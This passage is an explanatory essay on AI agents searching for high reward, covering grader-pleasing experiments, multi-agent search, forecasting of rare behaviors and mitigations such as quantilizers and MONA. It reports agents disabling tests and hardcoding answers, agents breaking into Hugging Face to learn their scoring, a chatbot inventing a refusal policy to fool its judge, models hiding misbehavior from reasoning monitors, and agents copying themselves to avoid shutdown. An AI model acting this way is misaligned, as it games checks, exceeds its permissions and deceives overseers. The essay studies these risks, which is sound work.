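These experiments are the best evidence so far that training can make a model try to satisfy its grader. But the rising trend comes from a single training run and from versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training. Most of the tasks were short. Reading thousands of false documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked for.

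The results also don't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning that would support almost any interpretation, because it is so full of guesses about what "they" want the model to think. The distinction may matter less than it seems in a search for superstimuli, since either motive gives the model a reason to look for high reward. But a schemer would stop looking once reward no longer helped it.

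### Reflex or pursuit

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that most of the odd behavior people see in current models is a search for reward. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. Claude Opus models, for example, tend to oversell their work, and they continue even after readily agreeing that the user dislikes it. An agent trying to please the user, or even to fool him, would change its tactics. The overselling looks to nostalgebraist more like a habit that was rewarded in training.

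Some evidence from inside the models fits this view. In the technical report on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by a reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers found internal activity that represented an awareness of being graded. When they suppressed this activity, the model scored lower in training, but its behavior changed mainly in superficial matters of style and presentation. The activity was also weaker in ordinary use than in training.

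A fixed reflex can't explain the experiments with false documents, though. Nobody had rewarded those copies of o3 for following the preferences in the documents, yet they changed their behavior to suit the new information about the grader. One of the researchers behind OpenAI's post made this point to nostalgebraist, who already accepted that models can adapt to what they think a grader wants, but thinks it depends heavily on the situation. Still, the documents stated exactly what would score well. The models showed flexibility by using that information, but they didn't have to discover it themselves, whereas the inventors of ice cream had to find out what people would like without being told.

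Other readers suggested that long runs without supervision are what matter. One described giving a model a few hundred tests and telling it to keep working until they all passed. He came back hours later to a message announcing success, and found that it had disabled 15 tests and written the answers to ten others into the code. Several also mentioned that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. If these readers are right, AI agents pursue reward most flexibly when they work alone for a long time, which is also when they can search the most.

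## How does the search of AI agents compare with that of a culture or a market?

When an AI agent seeks high reward, what it finds will depend on how well it searches. The table compares the searches of cultures, markets and AI agents. Its entries are rough judgments, because nobody has measured most of these properties the same way for all three.

| | Culture | Market | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
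| Candidates per day | A few per person, across millions of people | Dozens of live tests at each of the largest online companies | Hundreds of thousands where a computer can do the testing |
| Cost per trial | Spare time and ingredients, occasionally a life | Almost nothing for a change to an app, millions of dollars for a failed product | Cents or dollars of computing, plus the cost of any physical test |
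| Delay of feedback | Seconds for taste, decades for health | A day for an app, months or years for a food or drug | Seconds for a program, as long as for anyone else when the test involves people |
| Variety among searchers | High | Moderate, since rivals copy what sells | Low among copies of one model |
| Memory | Teaching and writing, with losses | Recipes and sales data, much of it secret | Files that copy perfectly, though a model's own knowledge usually changes only in training |
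| Planning instead of trying | Little | Some | A lot, in fields the model understands |

### 440 working years in 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem, open for some 90 years, was whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the agents worked for about 88 hours and proved that the fluid can do so if a smooth outside force acts on it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether the result drew on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

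Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours. That is as many hours as 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, or about eleven careers.

The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) counts the 88 hours from the launch of the first agents, and the company moved more agents onto the problem during that time. An agent-hour also differs from an hour of a mathematician's work. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or at least 40 per second each, which is faster than any mathematician writes. But some of those tokens must have gone into wrong turns and into repeating what other agents had already tried.

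OpenAI said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. The software developer Simon Willison points out that 300 billion tokens would cost that much at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one OpenAI used. The agents wrote those tokens across all the problems they attempted, and the Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million, or roughly $7 per agent-hour.

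The agents' search built on earlier results, and people directed it. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours each on a related problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. Together that is about two and a half working years. After they succeeded, OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and gave other agents the Euler result to start from. The staff asked some groups to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down and others to prove that they can. Later they collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others.

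The agents also started with a great deal of human culture, as the inventor of Tetris did. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed the approach of applying a smooth force.

### Ten thousand cooks with the same idea

Copies of one model tend to make similar guesses, which can waste much of a large search. Suppose a typical cook thinks of freezing sweet cream only once in a billion tries, but one cook in 1,000, who grew up beside a glacier, thinks of it once in 1,000 tries. A group of 10,000 different cooks will include about ten of these. If everyone makes 100 tries, those ten make 1,000 together and have a 63% chance of finding ice cream. Ten thousand copies of the typical cook make a million tries and have a 0.1% chance. They would need a billion tries to do as well as the mixed group.

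Researchers disagree about how repetitive language models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to open-ended requests on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Repeated answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will look somewhat alike. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The earlier study collected no human answers, so it can't show whether people's answers would have been more varied. But when the critics asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied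 of their 12 topics, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

Scientific hypotheses are closer to inventions than metaphors are. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a test based on about 100 papers in materials science and biology. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated hypotheses from a single model were. A laboratory that consults several models may therefore get much the same suggestion from each.

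Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, offer a formula for what this costs. If a group follows K different lines of reasoning, and each has a chance α of supplying a missing piece of evidence, the group recovers at least this share of the information it lacks:

1 − (1 − α)^K

With α = 0.3, one line of reasoning recovers 30%, two recover 51% and five recover 83%. Sixteen agents that all reason the same way count as one line of reasoning. In experiments with small models, two agents that reasoned differently could match or beat 16 identical ones. But the tasks were questions with known answers, and an open-ended search for something new might depend even more on variety.

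Repetition hinders a search less when the search builds on partial successes. After each improvement, the copies have a new starting point and can make guesses that none of them would have made at the beginning. That is how AlphaEvolve went from solving a logic puzzle to manipulating the guards.

### Do agents learn from each other?

Henrich's collective brain works because people copy one another's successes and still differ enough to add something new. AI agents can exchange findings too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents shared messages during the July 2026 test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

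Agents that share findings don't always search better. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, put ten agents in a game with 25 options, each with a different average payoff that the agents had to discover. In some games, an agent could look at what another agent had just chosen and earned. A conventional algorithm earned more when it could do this, but three language models earned 30% to 52% less per token. The drop was statistically significant for only one of the three.

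In 93% of the cases where an agent running on one model copied an option, that option was better than anything the agent had found alone. But once the agents saw a good option, they stopped looking for a better one. Agents running on another model sometimes took so long to decide whether and whom to copy that they used up their budget, and they made no choice in 19% of rounds.

In a second experiment, the agents wrote instructions for themselves and could copy and revise each other's. One model learned a little faster this way, and another used a third fewer tokens, but neither clearly outperformed agents that worked alone at the same total cost. By the end, most agents' instructions descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions.

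These models were much weaker than the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and each agent worked only for its own reward. OpenAI's staff kept their groups of agents apart at first and combined the findings later, which may have prevented the early copying that hurt Jha's agents. Agents left to themselves may not stay varied. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents' outputs grow more alike as they interact, and that the attempted remedies failed.

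Communication also grows faster than the group does. If everyone in a group reads one message from everyone else, ten agents do 90 readings and 10,000 do almost 100 million. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that communication grew with the square of the group's size in this way. Performance rose at first as agents joined, then fell as they repeated and confused each other. On logical reasoning tasks, performance could start to fall when the second agent joined.

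In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, inventions accumulated and agents set up institutions, but only when the population could survive, individual agents weren't overloaded, and agents could find and reuse what others had made. Having more agents or more intelligent ones was not enough by itself.

### Waiting for the result

The Navier–Stokes search had unusually reliable feedback because Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm with near certainty whether an argument holds. OpenAI needed another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean's language and verify it. Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that economics, law and running a business have no comparable check, and neither do most things people might ask an agent to do.

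Physical tests are also slow. Extra agents can run more tests at once, but they can't make any single test shorter. The semaglutide trial described earlier took 68 weeks. Ten rounds of such trials, with each new drug based on the results of the last, would take 13 years whether ten agents worked on them or 10,000.

How much this slows an agent's search depends on what its reward function measures. The fitness agent could learn within seconds that shaking a tracker raises the step count. If its reward counts hours of sleep, it has to wait until morning, and with one user it gets only 365 trials a year. A system serving a million people could run a million trials every night, but it could still improve only once a day. Agents are therefore likely to find superstimuli first where software supplies the reward quickly.

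A searcher can avoid much of this waiting by judging ideas before trying them. Byrnes distinguishes between testing an idea against new evidence, which is all natural selection can do, and judging whether the idea makes sense. Mathematicians relied on that kind of judgment for centuries, without any program to check their proofs.

Traditional cultures often searched without much explicit reasoning. In the arrow-making recipe that Slate Star Codex quotes, a right-handed bowman must use feathers from the bird's left wing, and the writer adds, "Does this really matter?" Market search uses somewhat more reasoning. Moskowitz, for example, calculated the best soda without having anyone taste every mixture.

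An AI agent could plan much further ahead, because it may know more about its reward function than any cook knows about hers. A cook can't look up how her brain scores sugar and fat, but an agent that can read its scoring program can work out what would score highly before it tries anything. This may be why o3 cheated so often on METR's research tasks.

### Was the human leap a one-off?

Some people who worry about AI expect a "sharp left turn," in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behavior fails to keep up. They often point to human history, in which people with much the same brains as their ancestors went from stone tools to spacecraft. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this rapid human progress had a cause that doesn't apply to AI.

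His explanation, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, is that nearly everything most animals learn is lost when they die. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge grows about 100,000 times faster than genes improve. Once people could pass on what they knew, they began to benefit from a great deal of learning that had previously been lost.

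Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, whereas evolution produced countless brains and what each had learned was lost. He grants that AIs could still speed up AI research or gather useful new data for themselves, but he expects the resulting progress to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study as it happens.

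Jan Kulveit replied the same year in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. He points out that animals have many ways of passing things on besides genes. Beavers leave dams to their young, and young animals imitate their parents. If passing on more knowledge had been so valuable, animals should have evolved to do it long before humans appeared, since they already had the means.

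Kulveit finds it at least as plausible that culture was a new kind of search, one that ran on many brains at once and continued when any one of them died. It found things like fire and trade. He imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits makes people 50% fitter. Guessing the string would take around 10^38 tries, but anyone who heard it could repeat it. People there could have had plenty of capacity for passing on knowledge but nothing worth passing on until someone found the string. If something similar happened in human history, AIs might also come across a discovery that suddenly makes many others possible.

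Pope answered that the channels other animals use were already full, so the head start they gave each generation didn't grow. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what removed the limit for humans. Kulveit seems right that nobody knows enough about this to rule out a sudden change.

For superstimuli, the disagreement is mostly about when agents would find them. If Pope is right, AI agents already have much of the benefit of culture because they learn from human writing, and further search should produce new discoveries steadily. If Kulveit's alternative is right, agents could find many strange rewards in a short time once they begin to build on each other's work. The experiments by Jha and colleagues suggest that language models don't yet build on each other's work well without help.

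Pope also objects to describing modern people as systems that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another, because a child today is a new learner who grows up with ice cream. That doesn't affect the argument about superstimuli, because the child's reward function is nearly the same as her ancestors'.

### When people take up what machines find

AI agents could also find things that people adopt. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) propose three conditions for a machine's strategy to become a lasting part of human culture. The strategy has to be hard for people to discover, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do.

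They tested this with 1,155 people and a game in which players made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each move. Someone who always took the best immediate move could earn at most 2,000 points. A player who accepted three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650. People dislike losses, so they rarely looked for this route. A cook who keeps only changes that improve her custard would likewise miss any better recipe she could reach only through worse ones. In five minutes of practice, a person got through six networks and a machine got through 1,000. The machines started with random moves, then settled on the same shortsighted strategy as people before finding the better one.

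The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first generation's players were machines. All later players were human, and each could choose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' scores but not which were machines.

In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 found the better strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. Nine of the 15 mixed populations still used the machines' strategy in the last generation. About 30% to 50% of the people in each generation of the mixed populations could explain in writing that accepting losses paid off.

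In a computer simulation of the experiment, including machines helped when people learned from the highest scorer, but not when they learned from someone picked at random. The difficulty of the strategies also mattered. In pilot tests, people found simple strategies without help, while long and precise ones were too hard to pass on.

A superstimulus would meet these conditions more easily than a strategy for a game. People can enjoy a dessert without learning how to, or understanding how a machine found it. Brinkmann and colleagues mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists use without having learned to make such predictions themselves. The six populations that lost the machines' strategy had to relearn it in every generation, but a company that owned a machine-made recipe or game could keep selling it.

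## Can the extremes be foreseen or limited?

An observer 100,000 years ago who watched people closely could have made some good guesses about their descendants. People liked ripe fruit and honey, so their descendants would probably look for sweeter food. People also liked company and winning, so their descendants would probably look for easier ways to get more of both. But the observer could have guessed only the general kind of thing people would seek, and could hardly have predicted specific examples such as ice cream or Tetris. Byrnes's list of surprises also includes raising puppies, which did not exist then. The closest thing was a wolf cub.

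People can make the same sort of guess about AI. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes invites readers to write down any reward function and offers to explain how an agent could game it. If the reward is a user's Spanish exam results over the next five years, for example, the agent might bribe or threaten the examiner. It might also make copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case the money helps with teaching Spanish. These examples convincingly illustrate the kinds of trouble that could arise, but Byrnes doesn't claim to know which trick a real agent would find.

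### Forecasting from a small test

Developers would like a more exact estimate, such as how likely a model is to do a particular bad thing over millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating this from a few hundred prompts.

For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model misbehaves, rather than checking once whether it does. This probability is usually tiny but rarely zero. They turn each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study floods and other record events, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the highest scores among a much larger number of prompts.

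Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. A straight line means the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have about a one-in-460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

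When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of how they can fail. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion requests will include about a hundred like it. If the dangerous prompt is unlike the others, the other prompts' scores may not reveal it. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts for all eleven models underestimated how likely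 the worst prompt was to make the model open with an offensive word.

A better forecaster can't solve this if ordinary prompts carry little information about rare ones, just as no one could have predicted people's response to candy from ancestral meals. So Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model until its most extreme scores fall close to the line. In their two main experiments, a game about guarding a password and a simulated world with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60.

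OpenAI has tried a more direct method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehavior were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Unlike the method of Jones and colleagues, this one can reveal behavior that nobody has thought to look for. An audit of the simulated replies would have found "calculator hacking," a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before the model came out. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, apparently because the simulated environment differed too much from the real one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also points out that this approach can't measure very rare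 events well.

All these forecasts are for a model that has finished learning. An agent that keeps learning is harder to predict, because one rare event can change how it behaves afterward. The fitness agent might have a one-in-a-million chance of putting the tracker on a paint shaker today, but if it does so once and is rewarded, it may do it every day after that. Jones and colleagues also had to name a behavior before they could measure how close a model came to it, so their method can't cover behaviors no one has thought of, as taking fentanyl would have been 100,000 years ago.

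A developer could instead search for the bad behavior before the agent finds it. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may turn up cases too rare to matter, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. The search can also be risky, since one method, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), requires building a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

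### Staying close to a trusted model

Even if nobody can foresee what an agent will find, developers can limit its search, usually by penalizing it for departing from the behavior of a trusted model. The penalty also makes the agent give up good strategies that the trusted model would rarely try.

The results are mixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a chatbot against a simple AI judge and varied the strength of the penalty by a factor of 100. The chatbot hacked its reward in much the same way at every strength. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports better results from penalizing changes in the situations an agent ends up in, rather than changes in its individual actions. This makes sense for the car that parks on a highway ramp to keep the average speed high, because braking is normal but sitting on a ramp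 forever is not. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another alternative, which steers training toward behavior that the reward model scores more accurately. It beat the usual penalty.

A deeper problem arises when the trusted model imitates people, as it usually does for chatbots. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a careful imitator is uncertain what people would do in situations that are new to it, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a person switching to some simple strategy and sticking with it. An agent that does this moves ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, away from the imitator in total, however long it continues.

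Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator. More training data helps, but extremely slowly, because simple new situations keep turning up. In their experiment with a real language model, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. When another model compared the transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better 89% of the time.

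As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure what people would do. This would make the limit reliable in theory, but nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently.

### Choosing from the top one percent

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit in her paper *Quantilizers*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the best action it can find.

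With q = 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. Adding up over all actions gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

If the trusted source causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the disastrous action has the highest score, in which case an ordinary maximizer would choose it.

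In the earlier dessert example, reducing the risk of harm also reduces the chance of getting an excellent dessert. One dessert in 1,000 was excellent, and one in a million was harmful but scored even higher. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks the harmful one once in 10,000 tries, but it picks an excellent one only a tenth of the time. With q = 0.1%, it nearly always picks an excellent dessert, but it picks the harmful one once in 1,000 tries.

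A quantilizer's guarantee is stronger than a limit on how far a chatbot can move from its original distribution of answers. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, a chatbot could raise the share of answers with enormous scoring errors from one in a million to 1% while moving only 0.08 nats from that distribution. A 1% quantilizer could raise the share to at most one in 10,000.

But q limits both the harm and the search. Picking from the top 1% gives 6.6 bits of selection, about as much as taking the best of 100. An agent could reliably find a one-in-a-billion dessert only if q were one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow a billion times the normal harm. The limit on harm also weakens over a series of choices. If a disaster takes three particular choices in a row, and the agent quantilizes each one separately at 1%, the disaster can become a million (100³) times as likely.

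Researchers have also tested a milder, related method that spreads the choice over several high scorers, so that one mistaken score can't decide the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tries this method on robot models and notes that it has reduced reward hacking in language models. Another option is to select only up to the point where true quality peaks, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold, but finding that point requires some way to measure true quality.

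### One approved step at a time

Many tricks for getting reward take several steps, and the early steps bring reward only later. Suppose a coding agent can replace its tests with ones that always pass. Replacing them earns no points, but the agent then gets 10 points when the new tests pass. Ordinary training credits those 10 points to the replacement too, so the agent learns to replace the tests.

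*MONA* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, removes that credit. In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," the agent learns only from the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgment of whether the step is a good idea in the long run. The agent then has no reason to replace the tests unless the overseer approves of replacing them. Because the foresight comes from the overseer, the agent gains little from long plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

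This is a promising way to prevent multi-step reward hacking, but it does much less to prevent a trick that is rewarded immediately, such as shaking a step tracker. The agent may also learn to propose steps that merely look good to the overseer.

MONA also rules out many good plans. In the network game from the machine-discovery experiment, players had to accept three losses before they could reach the largest gains. An overseer who didn't know the better strategy might well have disapproved of the first loss. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting for this reason. He thinks Silver and Sutton are right to want agents to find effective strategies that people don't understand, and that their colleagues who developed MONA are also right to treat such strategies as a danger.

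### Stopping the updates

Programmers could also stop updating what an agent wants, which Byrnes considered as a remedy for over-sculpting. If the agent then found a very rewarding trick, it would know about the trick without coming to prefer it.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a mathematical model of an agent that keeps learning from rewards and sometimes has to choose between finishing a task and following a rule. The agent counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice, and chooses in about those proportions. If people have rewarded following the rule 80 times and finishing the task 20 times, the agent breaks the rule 20% of the time. If it then goes through training that rewards only finished tasks, it breaks the rule 38% of the time after 30 rounds and half the time after 60. Ten times as much early experience would make this decline in rule-following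 ten times slower, but wouldn't prevent it.

Stopping the updates before that training would keep the agent at 20%, but it would also preserve any mistakes it had learned. Brennan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about absolute prohibitions, which no later training can weaken. Such prohibitions are worthwhile when one violation could be fatal and people are confident that the rule is right, but a mistaken one can be harmful because the agent can't unlearn it.

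A fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a prohibition, because a large enough reward outweighs it. If an agent loses 50 points for breaking a rule, it will still break the rule for a trick that earns 60. Superstimuli are a particular problem because their rewards are unusually large.

### Fix it and try again

In practice, developers rely heavily on the cycle of training, watching and correcting that Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop." In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent collected points by driving in circles while its boat was on fire. A programmer could fix this by giving points for following the course, or by removing the objects the boat kept hitting.

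Byrnes thinks this loop works well today and will keep working for a while, but he expects it to fail once agents become good enough at planning in the real world. Someone who thinks the cafeteria might be closed packs a lunch. Similarly, an agent that expects its programmers to interfere with its plans will make plans that survive the interference. It might hide what it is doing, or copy itself to another computer so that it is harder to turn off. Early attempts may fail, but Byrnes expects programmers to train those away and mistakenly conclude that they have solved the problem.

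There is already some evidence that correcting models can teach them to hide misbehavior. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of giving it up. Hiding it this way doesn't require the far-sighted planning Byrnes has in mind, so concealment may become a problem sooner than his argument suggests.

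One commenter on his post argued that the timing of the failure matters most. If the loop breaks before AI can do AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment to make further progress. If it breaks only after AI can do alignment research, AI may be able to help enough to fix it. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can improve its own capabilities but not yet its safety. Another commenter doubted that companies would learn from an early failure, since they keep releasing systems with known weaknesses.

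### The nearest thing not forbidden

Attempts to correct an agent can fail even if the agent never resists them. When programmers forbid a strategy, the agent may switch to the most similar one still allowed. This is called the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. Suppose honest work earns an agent 60 points, and 40 tricks earn 61, 62 and so on up to 100. Forbidding the best trick only lowers the agent's highest possible score from 100 to 99, and 39 tricks remain. The programmers have to block all 40 before honest work becomes the highest-scoring option.

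Liu and colleagues ran into something like this when they replaced their simple AI judge with one that reasons before giving a score. They had already seen chatbots try to manipulate judges, so they told the new judge to mark down such attempts. The chatbot manipulated the judge another way, by refusing to answer, inventing a policy that forbade the user's exact request, and then praising itself for following the policy. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that it wasn't allowed to write text.

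The small chatbot's trick of refusing to write also fooled judges it had not trained against. On a creative-writing test graded by GPT-4.1, it scored higher than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5. This is one of the best examples so far of an AI finding a strange way to get a high score. A person could have predicted that the chatbot would try to flatter or confuse the judge, but probably not that it would do so by refusing to write.

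Designer drugs are the closest human parallel, since sellers kept moving to substances that the law did not yet cover. Bans on whole families of drugs slowed the arrival of new ones, which suggests that broad rules are better than rules against particular tricks. Programmers could also try to imitate Britain's tax on sugary drinks, designing rules so that the nearest strategy an agent can still use is one they would be happy with.

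### Help from AI, and strange motives that stay safe

If AI agents can try thousands of ways to cheat, defenders can use other agents to test as many ways to stop them. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated AI researchers had reduced ten measurable failures in small models.

However, those failures were measurable, so the automated researchers had a score to work toward. Byrnes doubts that the approach will extend to the hardest alignment questions. An agent whose reward depends on people's approval would learn to produce ideas that convince them, and he notes that alignment researchers have disagreed for years, so some of them must find wrong arguments convincing. His commenter was more hopeful, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. This may well be true of a test for flattery, but a claim about how a much more capable agent will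 behave is harder to check.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether strange motives are such a problem. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that AI trained with current methods will have alien drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as possible could make the future nearly worthless. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI could have very odd tastes and still be safe, as long as it refused when it mattered.

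Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition programs. Some pictures fool these programs but would never fool a person, so the programs evidently don't recognize images the way people do. They are still reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those they were trained on. He also complains that people who worry about AI count its bad behavior in new situations as evidence but ignore its good behavior.

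That complaint is fair, but an agent searching for high reward may go looking for the cases that fool it, which an image program doesn't do. Carlsmith acknowledges the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, in which an AI with a long-term goal might find a way to pursue it that its refusals don't cover. The stranger the AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict when it will refuse.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after Carlsmith wrote his essay, gives some support to both sides. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, so any reluctance they had was too weak or didn't apply. But Brennan and colleagues note that the investigation also documented refusals and restraint. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down opportunities for power. If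 people have to rely on this at all, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.
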